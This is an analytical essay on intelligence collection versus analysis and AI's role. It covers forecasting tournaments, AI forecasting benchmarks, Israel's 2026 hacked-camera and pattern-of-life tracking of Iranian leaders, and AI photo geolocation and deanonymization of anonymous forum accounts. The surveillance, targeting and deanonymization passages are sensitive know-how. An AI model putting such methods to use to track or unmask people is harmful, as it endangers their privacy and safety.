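After the September attacks, agencies shared more information. The State Department put many diplomatic cables on a classified network that the military also used. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 of them and gave them to WikiLeaks. The department then cut off the network's access to the cables.

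Giving one AI system all of a government's holdings would make such a theft more damaging. If a government has ten separate archives of equal size, each with a 1 percent chance of theft in a year, it loses an average of 1 percent of its secrets a year. One combined archive with the same 1 percent chance has the same average loss, but a single theft takes everything, including whatever the government would have used to work out which sources were now in danger. The combined archive would probably also have more users and administrators, which would increase the chance of theft.

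A combined system could also leak secrets through its answers. An official who asks the same question two days in a row and gets a much more confident answer the second time can infer that new information has arrived and perhaps guess its source. A planted document could affect every estimate in the government instead of one agency's. The government could also use a system that combines foreign intelligence with tax, health and police records to watch its own population.

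Some of these risks are avoidable. Cryptographers have devised ways for two organisations to find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the others. Regularly comparing the CIA's list of people at the Kuala Lumpur meeting with immigration records could have revealed Mihdhar's arrival, although the software would have had to allow for the many spellings of Arabic names in the Latin alphabet. Or an AI could read everything but tell an analyst only that another office has a relevant file and whom to ask. Even that would reveal a little, and the analyst would still depend on the other office to answer, as the *Cole* investigators did in June 2001, when they had Mihdhar's name but could not get the rest of the information.

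### What a perfect reasoner would have done

| Given to the reasoner | September 2001 | Minab |
|---|---|---|
| The same file | At the CIA, it would have told the FBI and the State Department about both men by March 2000. At the FBI, it could not have known about Mihdhar's visa. | It would have judged the entry too old to trust. It might have recognised the school if it had the 2019 imagery. |
| All holdings | It would probably have identified both men, and found their visas, before they landed in January 2000. | It would have found the analyst's note and the public evidence, and recommended taking the school off the list. |
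| All holdings and control of tasking | It could have had both men followed in California, which might have led to other hijackers. | Little would change, because existing pictures already showed a school. |

In the 2001 case, the CIA had enough in its own files to raise the alarm, so access was not the only limit. Dozens of its people read the cables but didn't act on them. But access was decisive for the FBI agents who would have had to find the men. A superhuman analyst at the CIA would have helped those agents only if the agency had let it share its findings with them.

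Finding the two men might not have stopped the attacks, since 17 other hijackers would still have been free. But the commission thought the government could have held both for immigration violations or as witnesses in the *Cole* case, and that detaining them could have derailed the plot. With access to all the agencies' files, the reasoner would also have had an FBI agent's July 2001 memo from Phoenix about extremists training at flight schools. It would have known about the August arrest of Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student in Minnesota whom local agents suspected of planning a hijacking. It might have guessed that the plot involved aircraft, but no known file gave the date and the targets.

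At Minab, better collection would have added almost nothing, because the United States already had the information and it was also on public websites. The targeting staff's knowledge was limited mainly by access, but commanders had also chosen to ignore a warning. If most entries on Iranian targets carried a similar warning, commanders could not have used it to tell which entries were wrong. An AI with access to the 2019 note could have told them that this particular building was a school, and they would have found that much harder to ignore for the sake of speed.

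## Forecasting tournaments that compared open and secret information

Forecasting tournaments come closer to a real experiment than cases like Pearl Harbor or the Minab strike, which historians can't rerun. The organisers ask people with different information the same questions, record their answers before anyone knows the outcome, and score them all by the same rule. From 2010, US intelligence agencies sponsored several such tournaments. One study compared volunteers who had only public information with analysts who could read secret reports.

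### How to score a probability

The usual scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives a border clash an 80 percent chance and it happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If there is no clash, the score is 0.8² = 0.64. Someone who says 50 percent every time scores 0.25.

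Exaggerating confidence makes a forecaster's score worse on average. A forecaster who believes a clash is 70 percent likely expects a score of 0.21 if they report 70 percent and a worse 0.30 if they report 100 percent. Some researchers add the squared errors for both possible outcomes, which doubles every score but leaves percentage comparisons unchanged.

### Analysts with secrets against volunteers without them

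The analysts traded in the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which ran on a classified network. Participants spent points on shares that paid out if an event happened, so a share trading at 60 percent of its full payout implied a 60 percent chance. The market received about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people before its funding ended in 2020, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

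The agencies' research arm, IARPA, also paid teams of outside researchers to compete at forecasting world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It recruited thousands of volunteers and each year named the most accurate 2 percent "superforecasters".

Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and his colleagues compared the two groups on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The project's best method had an average error of about 0.15 and the analysts' market had one of about 0.23, so the outsiders' error was roughly 35 percent lower.

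This result became the popular claim that superforecasters beat the CIA by 30 percent, which is wrong in several ways. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, explain that the outside pool mixed ordinary volunteers with superforecasters, and that there was no superforecaster market that year to compare with the analysts' market. The 30 percent figure appeared in a Washington Post column in November 2013, when fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed, so it probably came from other data.

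The two groups also combined their forecasts differently. The project's best method used people's latest estimates, gave more weight to people with better records, more expertise and higher scores on psychological tests, and then pushed the combined figure towards 0 or 100 percent. This last step makes sense when people have different evidence. If three forecasters start from even odds and independent clues bring each of them to 70 percent, the clues together justify about 93 percent, while a plain average would stay at 70.

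It is fairer to compare the outsiders' prediction market with the analysts' market. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review by the consultancy Arb, technicalities and Misha_Yagudin (2022) conclude that the two did about as well as each other. This is consistent with a remark quoted in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that the project's lead over the analysts was 25 or 30 percent, about the same as the superforecasters' lead over the project's own market.

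| Forecasters | Information | How their forecasts were combined | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | Public and classified | Market | 0.23 |
| Volunteers | Public | Market | About the same |
| Volunteers | Public | Plain average | Notably worse |
| Volunteers | Public | Weighted and pushed towards 0 or 100 percent | 0.15 |
| Analysts | Public and classified | Weighted and pushed towards 0 or 100 percent | Unknown |

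The three rows for volunteers show how much analysis can improve when collection stays the same. A better way of combining the volunteers' opinions cut the error sharply without any new facts. The two market rows suggest that secret information added little on these questions. The missing result in the last row would be the most useful to an intelligence service, because better methods might have revealed an advantage from secret information that the analysts' market failed to use.

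The comparison has other limitations. Goldstein's team picked the winning method after seeing the results, although several others came within 2 percent of it. The analysts' market had few trades, which makes prices less reliable. A commenter on the review by technicalities and Misha_Yagudin adds that analysts may have been betting outside their specialities. For example, an expert on the Horn of Africa could have been forecasting the price of the rouble. He also cites experiments in which people gave information more weight because it was secret.

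### The market against the agencies' own reports

A prediction market is not how agencies normally forecast. They write reports, and Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, tested the analysts' market against 99 forecasts from 41 of them. The reports expressed likelihood in words, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability that each passage implied. The market's probabilities missed the outcome by an average of 0.302, and those taken from the reports missed by 0.416. (These are plain differences, not squared ones.)

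The market had fresher information because its questions opened weeks or months after the reports came out. To allow for this, the readers also estimated what each report would imply in light of later events. This adjustment lowered the reports' error only to 0.394.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, found a serious weakness in this test. The five readers made their own forecasts before reading each report, and those who forecast poorly also extracted poor forecasts from the reports. The readers' own forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.194, almost the same as the market's 0.188, even though each reader worked alone. Mandel concluded that the study had in effect compared the market with five analysts, and had not shown whether the market was better than the reports.

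His criticism leaves two of the findings fairly secure. First, the reports were often unclear. On 22 of the 83 questions that had more than one reader, the readers' estimates of what the report meant differed by 50 percentage points or more. Second, the reports contained evidence that some readers used better than the authors did. In 37 cases, a reader moved their forecast in the opposite direction from a report's conclusion after reading it, and 32 of those changes were improvements, though this is a small number of cases.

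The market had little influence, regardless of its accuracy. One official told Samotin and colleagues that only 10 to 20 finished reports had ever cited it. The researchers interviewed 25 national security professionals about why it had so little influence. Sixty percent pointed to bureaucratic politics, such as experts' fear of losing status, and 56 percent to a lack of interest in numerical probabilities. Only 8 percent blamed the difficulty of using the system or understanding how it produced its numbers.

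### Bias, information and noise

The tournament data also show which kind of error good forecasters avoid. In a 2021 article in Management Science, Ville Satopää, Marat Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers divided forecasting error into three parts. Bias is a consistent error in one direction, such as always expecting trouble. Noise is random variation unrelated to the outcome, as when an analyst reads the same evidence differently on Monday and Friday. Information is the extent to which forecasts rise and fall with what happens.

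An invented example shows how noise, bias and information affect the Brier score, where lower is better. Suppose an analyst follows many border crises, and the evidence in each supports a 20 percent chance of war. If she says 20 percent every time, her average score will be 0.16. If her forecasts are noisy, with half at 5 percent and half at 35 percent, it rises to about 0.18. If she is biased and always says 30 percent, it is 0.17. Better reasoning can bring her score down to 0.16, but to go lower she needs a source that can distinguish the riskier crises from the others. If an agent's reports showed that half the crises had no risk of war and half had a 40 percent risk, her score could fall to 0.12.

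Satopää and his co-authors could not see the true probabilities, so they estimated bias, noise and information with a statistical model. In the model, an event happens if a hidden quantity is high enough, and each forecast is an imperfect reading of that quantity. They fitted the model to pairs of groups: volunteers with and without training, teams and individuals, and superforecasters and everyone else. Then they calculated how much of the gap in Brier scores would disappear if one group's bias, noise or information matched the other's.

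Noise reduction mattered in all three comparisons and accounted for roughly half of the overall improvement. Lower bias and better information contributed about a quarter each. The large share from noise reduction was a surprise, because the project had designed its training mainly to reduce bias.

All these volunteers could search the same internet, so the information part measures how well they found and used public facts, not any access to secret collection. About three-quarters of the improvement came from making fewer errors with the information they had. That is encouraging for AI, because an intelligence agency can run a model on the same file a hundred times and average the answers, which removes much of the noise. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that every run shares, such as a belief learned from the agency's own past reports. The percentages also describe the gap between better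 and worse volunteers, not how much of an agency's total error is noise.

### The horse-race handicappers

The psychologist Paul Slovic ran a smaller experiment in the early 1970s on how extra data affects judgment. Richards Heuer, the CIA veteran whose work on deception appears above, described it in his book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* as a warning to analysts who keep asking for more data.

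Slovic recruited eight experienced handicappers, people who predict horse races for a living or as serious bettors. He showed them 88 kinds of information from racing records, such as a horse's past finishes and the weight it carried, and asked which they would most want. He then gave them real data from 40 past races, with identifying details removed. Each handicapper predicted every race four times, using his top 5, 10, 20 and 40 items.

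On average, the handicappers picked the winner about 17 percent of the time, whether they had 5 items of information or 40. Their confidence was close to that figure at first, but it rose to over 30 percent as they received more data.

Heuer concluded that analysts often have enough information already and would gain more from re-examining their assumptions. This is reasonable advice, but the experiment is weak evidence about the value of a spy. The handicappers received the items they most wanted first, so by design they thought each later item less useful. Much of the later information repeated what they knew, and none of it was inside information, such as a report that a horse was lame.

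The extra items probably had some value that a better analyst could have used. People seem unable to weigh 40 items at once, but software can, and the successful betting models of the 1980s combined many facts about each horse. Software can also check its confidence against the results of thousands of past races.

### AI forecasters catch up

In July 2025 the best models beat the human crowd on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, but still did significantly worse than a group of expert forecasters (Lu 2025, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*).

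A year later the gap had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. Some of the benchmark's questions come from regular data series, such as share prices or counts of armed clashes, and AI had matched superforecasters on these by May. The rest come from prediction sites and more often concern one-off events. Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the typical superforecaster on those too.

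Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people who worked mostly alone and rarely updated, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. The institute says its statistical adjustment for the age of the human forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has a financial interest in the answer.

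Its other main objection is that a system can score well by copying the market price. ForecastBench supplies the current price with questions from prediction sites, and the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had reliably beaten the price they were given. Those forecasters included the superforecasters, so the finding suggests that these questions are a poor place to look for a forecaster who is better than both people and machines, and it does little to show that people are better than machines.

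Metaculus compares AI forecasts with current human forecasts. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question, a difference far too small to be significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the team of the ten best.

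Superforecasters can still sometimes beat a market. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives them an average Brier score of 0.086 on 16 US Senate races in November, against 0.101 for the betting site Polymarket. Those scores assume a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still undecided, but the superforecasters would have led either way. Sixteen races held on one day are a small sample, because a single national swing can make many forecasts right or wrong together.

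AI forecasters' main strength may be research. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) changed his mind about AI forecasting after a year of thinking it was well behind. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, and says that a model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. This work is partly collection and processing of public material. An AI that forecasts better than a person has often read more, so its score alone doesn't show that it reasons better from the same information.

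It is unclear how much more accurate forecasts can become. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* estimates that professional forecasters on Metaculus score about 0.13 better than someone who answers 50 percent to everything, which would put them near 0.12. Some of the remaining error is chance, some reflects facts that the forecasters could not see, and some is bad judgment. A better analyst could reduce only the last part, and nobody has measured its size. So far, AI has matched the best people on such questions at much greater speed, but it has not shown the superhuman inference that agencies hope for.

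### What the questions leave out

To settle the questions behind the 99 forecasts in Stastny and Lehner's study, the market's administrators relied mainly on news outlets such as the BBC and Reuters, though they could also use classified reports. Most questions therefore asked whether a publicly visible event would happen by a certain date. Many of these were mysteries, meaning questions whose answers nobody yet knew, and spies help least with those.

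Much of what intelligence services want to know consists of hidden facts about the present, which a tournament cannot always score. In 2002, a tournament could have asked whether UN inspectors would report finding chemical weapons in Iraq by the following March, but it could not have scored a question about whether Iraq had any, because the answer became clear only after the invasion. A tournament also cannot ask outsiders a question whose wording would reveal what a government knows. The 139 questions in Goldstein's comparison therefore probably understate the value of secret collection, though by how much is unknown.

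Most tournament questions, such as whether July will be the warmest on record, don't involve an opponent trying to mislead the forecasters. Before it attacked in October 2023, Hamas spent years giving Israel reasons to think it wanted calm. A forecaster asked every month from May 2021 to September 2023 whether Hamas would invade that month could have answered "no" each time and had a perfect score just before the attack.

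Average scores also barely distinguish forecasters who warn of rare disasters from those who don't. If an attack occurs on one night in 1,000, a forecaster who always says zero scores 0.00100. Another forecaster notices danger signs on 25 nights, including the night of the attack. She says 4 percent on each of those nights and zero on the rest, and scores 0.00096. Their scores are nearly equal, but only her forecasts would give a commander a reason to put soldiers on alert. An agency that chose its AI by average Brier score could easily pick the less useful one.

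Unprecedented events are hard to forecast even when someone asks about them. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, that year. It solved one in September. One surprise at 5 percent proves little, but Alexander describes a run of similar underestimates of AI progress. He also reports that about a year ago AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what would follow if something else happened first. Leaders often ask these, for example whether a neighbour would attack if they moved a brigade to the border. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still worse than the best people at answering them.

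The largest part of an analyst's work that tournaments leave out is thinking of the question. Forecasters are given the questions, and a good question already identifies a possibility worth considering. If someone at Israel's Southern Command had been required to estimate each week the chance that thousands of fighters would cross the fence, the estimate might have been low, but someone would have considered the possibility. Even the list of dangers that Halevi wrote the night before the attack did not include it.

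AI could help here, because it can draft and answer far more questions than any human staff. Cassi's system already breaks each question into smaller ones before it searches for evidence. An intelligence service could have a model turn every captured plan and unusual purchase into a question with a deadline, and update the answers daily. Most of the answers would be low probabilities of disastrous events, and someone would still have to decide which ones justified moving a satellite or alerting a senior commander.

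## Tehran, 2026: years of collection and the algorithms that used it

On the morning of 28 February 2026, Israeli aircraft killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, in central Tehran. The strike opened the war, and missiles hit the school in Minab the same day. To carry out the strike, Israel had to know whether Khamenei would be in a particular place at a particular hour, a kind of secret that forecasting tournaments seldom cover.

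### How the services found him

The fullest account is The Irish Times' *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution*, a reprinted Financial Times article. Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier and was sending the pictures to servers in Israel. One camera near Pasteur Street, where Khamenei had his offices, showed where the bodyguards and drivers of senior officials parked their own cars. Israel had also penetrated the mobile phone networks. That Saturday, the cameras and phone networks showed officials heading to a meeting with Khamenei on schedule. Both people said the Americans had something "more concrete", a human source.

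According to The Irish Times' *How CIA intelligence enabled the strike that killed Iran's supreme leader* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, the CIA had tracked Khamenei for months before it learned of the meeting and that he would be there. The US and Israel had planned to attack at night but moved the strike to about 9.40 in the morning. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026), Israeli officials reject the idea of a single breakthrough. They say Israel had monitored Khamenei's almost weekly gatherings with his closest advisers for much of the past year.

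Almost all of this comes from people who would not give their names. In *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent*, Kang and Mednick (2026) cite two anonymous sources for the camera hacking. One of them gave nearly the same details as the Financial Times had, so the two reports may share a source. Intelligence officials also have reasons to mislead reporters. They might credit cameras that Iran already knew about to protect an agent, or mention an agent to make Iranian officials suspect one another.

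Public statements give some support to the claim that the cameras were hacked. An exile group claimed in 2022 to have broken into more than 5,000 cameras around Tehran, and in September 2025 a senior Iranian member of parliament said that all the cameras at the city's intersections were "in the hands of Israel". The claim about a human source has no comparable support, and the CIA declined to comment.

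### Finding a leader through his guards

Even if a leader stays off the phone, his guards still have to travel to work. Israel used the guards' routines to build what intelligence officers call a pattern of life, a record of where people normally go, when, and with whom. According to the Financial Times, algorithms added each guard's address, working hours and route to work to a file, along with the official he usually protected. If a driver nearly always works for the defence minister, his car outside the compound is evidence that the minister is inside.

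Israel also used social network analysis, which maps people as points and their contacts as lines. An aide of modest rank who connects several otherwise separate groups stands out on this map and may be worth watching more closely than a general. The method revealed unexpected centres of decision-making in billions of data points.

The table separates what each part contributed.

| Part | What it supplied | What it could not supply |
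|---|---|---|
| Traffic cameras | Guards' cars and routines, and officials' arrivals on the day | Anything that happened indoors |
| Phone networks | Contacts and movements of people around the leaders | Conversations held away from any phone |
| Human source | The most concrete confirmation of the meeting | A continuous record of hundreds of officials |
| Algorithms | Links between guards, addresses, shifts and officials | Any fact that nobody had collected |

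Some invented numbers show how the evidence could combine. Suppose Khamenei's habits alone gave a 70 percent chance of his being at the compound that morning. If officials were five times as likely to arrive on schedule when he was there as when he wasn't, seeing them arrive would raise the chance to 92 percent. If a trusted agent was 20 times as likely to report him there when he was as when he wasn't, such a report would raise it further, to 99.6 percent, provided the agent and the cameras would not be wrong for the same reason. The agent's report without the cameras would have given 98 percent. The difference between 92 and 98 percent matters when a failed strike would send the target into hiding.

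### More footage than anyone could watch

Israel could not have used most of what it collected without algorithms. Kang and Mednick report that Iran has installed tens of thousands of cameras in Tehran. Even 10,000 cameras would produce 240,000 hours of video a day, and watching it all would take 30,000 people, each watching one screen for eight hours. Kang and Mednick write that teams of analysts once took weeks or months to search footage for particular people and vehicles, and that AI can now do it in real time. Raz Zimmt, a former member of Israel's Unit 8200, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI let Israel use data that was "always available but was previously impossible to process".

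The United States had faced the same problem a decade earlier, when its drones over Iraq and Syria recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Pentagon officials estimated at the time that 20 analysts working round the clock could examine only about a tenth of the footage from a sensor that filmed a whole town at once. Robert Cardillo, who headed the US imagery and mapping agency, said in 2017 that it would take eight million analysts to examine the next 20 years of commercial satellite pictures by hand. In April of that year the deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, set up Project Maven to have software pick out vehicles, people and other objects in the drone footage. The Maven Smart System that US staff used in the Iran war grew out of this project.

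Such figures don't measure the value of the unexamined material. Most of it showed empty roads and fields, so analysts who chose the right tenth to watch would have lost little by ignoring the rest. The officials were also seeking money for new software. In Tehran the unwatched footage was probably worth more, because finding a guard's routine requires matching sightings from many cameras over many weeks.

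The Israeli software achieved this by doing clerical work for a whole city at once. A careful clerk could recognise a car, note the time and look up its driver. The case is therefore strong evidence that processing can be the limiting factor, but weak evidence about superhuman analysis, because the software did not reason better than a person. Israeli officials called the newest AI platform one of the most consequential espionage advances of the past decade, but they have not publicly explained how it works or how often it is wrong.

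### How long the access took

Sima Shine, a former Mossad official, traced the operation to an order she said Prime Minister Ariel Sharon gave Mossad head Meir Dagan in 2001: "What I need is Iran." Dagan took over the agency only in 2002, so the date may be slightly wrong, but the priority was more than two decades old by the time of the strike.

Much of the digital access was newer. Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many of the capabilities came into use after an exchange of cyberattacks with Iran about five years ago. While Israel openly disrupted petrol stations and cash machines, Unit 8200 secretly broke into phone systems, cameras and security databases. Some of the databases listed where Iran's leaders would go in an emergency. During the 12-day war of June 2025, the United States also learned how Khamenei and the Revolutionary Guards moved and communicated under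 pressure.

Iran made collection easier by building systems to control its own people. It had installed many of the cameras in response to protests, and had routed the country's internet traffic through central hubs so it could cut citizens off. A hacker who got into one of those hubs could also read the messages of the regime's guards and advisers.

Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran* explains why access of this kind takes time. Anyone can find a badly protected home camera, but government cameras usually sit on a private network that outsiders can't reach. Security researcher Matt Brown calls getting into that network "the hard part". An intelligence service might buy the same camera models and take them apart to look for unknown flaws, or tamper with equipment before delivery. Inside the network there may be no passwords, because the designers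 assumed intruders would never get that far.

AI could shorten some of this work, since finding a flaw in a camera's software is largely a reasoning problem. Better reasoning would then lead to new collection, as it did with the Japanese naval codes. AI would help less with a human source, who may need years to reach a post where he hears about the leader's meetings.

### Could a rival have done it with better AI alone?

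Another state with a far better AI model but no hacked networks and no agent in Tehran would have known where Khamenei's compound was, and it could have bought satellite pictures. It might also have watched some of the nearly 2,000 unprotected cameras that a scan found in Iran this year, though probably few of them had a view of the entrance that mattered.

Careful reasoning from this material might even have led to the wrong conclusion, that Khamenei was underground. Talks had stalled, American forces had gathered nearby, and Israel had killed many Iranian commanders in a surprise attack eight months earlier. Khamenei also had two bunkers that Israel's bombs couldn't reach, and one of the Financial Times's sources said it was unusual for him not to be in one of them in wartime. A month later, Israeli officials who had seen the intelligence were still amazed that he had stayed above ground,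 and one said that "nobody can explain it".

States and armed groups have gained from hacked cameras without Israel's software. Before its attack in October 2023, Hamas used Israeli cameras to follow army patrols, according to Israeli media. Iran used cameras in Jerusalem in 2025 to see missile damage that Israeli censors had kept off television. Both tasks were simpler than following hundreds of officials, and a few people could have done them by watching the right camera feeds.

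### What Iran changed afterwards

Iran had tried to protect itself before the strike by ordering officials and security staff in June 2025 to stop using internet-connected devices (Iran International, *Iran bans use of internet-connected devices by officials and security staff*, 2025). Israeli officials described the crackdown on guards' phones as a temporary setback, because guards checked their phones as soon as their shifts ended.

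After the strike, Iran took stronger measures. *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) notes that the government shut down the internet nationwide about four hours into the attack. Uren thinks this was partly its usual response to unrest, but suggests that a very successful hacking campaign may also prompt its victim to cut the connections the hackers depend on. War also made the records Israel had built up less useful, since people under bombardment stop keeping to their routines.

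Khamenei's son Mojtaba, who was wounded in the strike and succeeded his father a week later, went into hiding. Ynet, citing The Times of London, reported in August that he had apparently not touched a phone or laptop for more than 150 days. His statements came out only in writing. Rami Igra, a former Mossad official, thought any messages must pass on paper through several layers of couriers, and that Israel could reach Mojtaba only by recruiting someone in contact with him.

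This is close to a natural experiment, because the same two services were looking for the holder of the same office, presumably with software at least as good as in February, but most of the useful signals had stopped. By August they were still trying to find out whether he was alive. Human sources may not be able to settle even that. Israel Hayom's *The hunt for Iran's hidden Supreme Leader* (2026) quotes another former Mossad agent, Avner Avraham, as saying that Iran uses body doubles and that people delivering food cannot tell whether they are feeding the leader. If there were three convincing doubles, an agent who saw one of the four men would have a one in four chance of having seen Mojtaba.

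The comparison has flaws. Israel may know more than it has acted on. Gerecht (2026) wrote in June that Israeli officials gave the impression they could still kill him, and a former senior US intelligence official told The Times that the US and Israel had "probably killed enough Iranian leaders for now". The wider leadership also did not disappear as completely as he did. Israel's military counted more than 250 senior officials killed in the month after the first strike, so Israel had clearly kept some of its access.

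While in hiding, Mojtaba could give only broad guidance on negotiations, according to US officials quoted by CBS News and cited in Arab News' *Iran's supreme leader cut off from direct contact amid strike fears* (2026). *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) describes the political damage from his absence at his father's main funeral ceremonies, for which he did not provide even a written message. Even when hostile collection no longer finds anything, it can therefore weaken a government by forcing its leader to stay silent.

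### Finding leaders and changing a government

Israel wanted to end the threat from Iran's missiles and allied armed groups, block its path to a nuclear weapon, and weaken the government enough for someone to topple it. A month into the war, The Philadelphia Inquirer described these goals as elusive. More militant officials had often replaced those killed, and the hoped-for protests had not begun. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Militant Republic of Iran* (2026) judged in September that the new military leaders were at least as aggressive as their predecessors. In November, according to Babel Street's *Iran Conflict Updates* (2026), Iran was still demanding recognised control of the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil route, and preparing for renewed conflict.

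Just Security's *How Good is Our Intelligence on Iran?* argues that the successful targeting may have hidden a serious gap in collection. The United States and Israel could find Iran's leaders but seemed surprised when Iran attacked more than a dozen countries and closed the strait. The article calls for agents who know the leadership's plans as well as agents who know where a target will be.

*Missing Intelligence*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, puts more of the blame on the White House. Weeks before the war, the CIA reportedly assessed that hardliners from the Revolutionary Guards could replace Khamenei. Its director, John Ratcliffe, reportedly called plans for regime change "farcical", and military planners had prepared for decades for the strait to close. If these leaks are accurate, the agencies already had a good answer to the most important question, and neither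 more cameras nor a better analyst would have changed the result.

The two explanations apply to different questions. The time of a meeting was a secret, while Iran's behavior after its leader's death was largely a mystery before the strike, because it depended on people who did not yet know they would be in charge. An agent might still have reported their contingency plans.

### The same access with ordinary analysts

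Running the replay test in reverse on the Tehran case means supposing that Israel and the United States had the same cameras, phone intercepts and human source in February, but only people and ordinary databases to analyze the material.

Analysts without the algorithms would probably still have found Khamenei. He lived openly at a known address and met his advisers almost every week. A few dozen people could have watched the cameras around one compound, and they needed no algorithm to use the agent's report. The CIA found Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, by tracking one of his couriers, years before current AI existed. Without the algorithms, analysts might have been slower to learn which guard worked for whom, and so less certain about who else was in the compound. Israeli military doctrine already required two senior officers, working independently, to confirm the target's location,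 so people had to make the final check with or without the algorithms.

The rest of the campaign would have suffered much more. If tracking one official by hand took 20 analysts, a government would readily assign that many to the supreme leader, but tracking 250 officials would take 5,000. Speed mattered too. In June 2025, according to a former Israeli officer, Israel redirected missiles in flight as an Iranian general moved from his office to a nearby apartment. If analysts had needed a day to match the footage, the missiles would have been sent to an empty office.

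## What AI can find in public, purchased and encrypted data

In Tehran, Israel's software had years of hacked footage to analyze. The main objection to the idea of a collection limit is that a good enough analyst could do without such footage by extracting new raw information from material that anyone can obtain. American codebreakers did something similar with the Japanese navy's messages. An AI might do it by working out where somebody took a photograph, who is writing under a false name, or what an encrypted message says.

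CSIS's *Intelligence in a Transparent World* makes the objection in economic terms: "Information is cheap. Processing it is expensive, and sense-making is exquisite." On this view, true secrets still exist but are far rarer than they used to be.

Kruus and colleagues take a similar view. They ran a preliminary experiment and proposed a taxonomy of the "ground truth" questions that their imagined data centre of analysts could answer. These questions are factual, so they are closer to secrets than to mysteries, but somebody would first have to collect or buy the data that the system combines. Tests of single skills are better evidence on the objection, because researchers can hold the evidence fixed and see what better reasoning adds.

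### Locating a photograph

GeoGuessr is an online game in which players look at a street scene and guess where in the world it is. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 500 scenes from the game and compared their results with those of three champion players. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the right country 91 percent of the time, and the reigning world champion 97 percent. None of the champions saw all 500 scenes, so the gap is approximate.

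The players could also explain their answers by pointing to details such as bollards, soil and the shape of number plates. The models often cited evidence that was not in the picture, and they tended to settle on a country first and then list reasons for it. Some small models' explanations matched the experts' only slightly better than those of a model that was given the location but not the picture. In intelligence work, somebody has to check a location before acting on it. They can confirm a real detail, such as a bollard's black cap, but waste time looking for one the model invented.

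Ordinary photographs are harder to locate. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer general-purpose models on 4,536 pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Gemini 3.8 Flash placed 24 percent of them within a kilometre of the right spot, and GPT-6.1 Sol placed 17 percent. On 5,000 street-level pictures from the mapping site Mapillary, Gemini named the right country 66 percent of the time and GPT 58 percent.

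Specialised programs, which compare a picture with a large database of pictures whose locations are known, had seemed to do better, partly because the database contained other pictures by many of the same photographers. The best program placed 33 percent of the Flickr pictures within a kilometre, but only 12 percent when the researchers removed those other pictures. The effect was even larger for a simple program that copies the location of the most similar picture. In the 568 cases where that picture was by the same photographer, the program was right to within a kilometre 78 percent of the time, but only 5 percent of the time when the researchers excluded the photographer's other pictures.

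Although this is a flaw when the test is used to compare AI models, it means that an intelligence service can locate a photograph much more easily if it already holds others by the same person. In those 568 cases, the photographs already held contributed far more than the reasoning did.

The general-purpose models did create new information, since they supplied locations for pictures that came without them. An intelligence service with a million pictures from a war zone could learn a lot from a method that places a quarter of them within a kilometre of their true location, but it would first need to know which quarter. Jiang and colleagues measured how often the models were right, but not whether the models could identify which of their answers were accurate.

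### Putting names to anonymous accounts

Research on anonymous accounts does deal with confidence. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports precision and recall for each test. Precision is the share of the system's identifications that are correct. Recall is the share of the people it could have identified that it does identify. A system can raise its precision by making no identification when it is unsure, but this lowers its recall.

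For the first test, they found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from each user's profile and gave the rest to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer in nearly all the other cases. Each search cost between one and four dollars and took minutes, while a human investigator might have needed hours.

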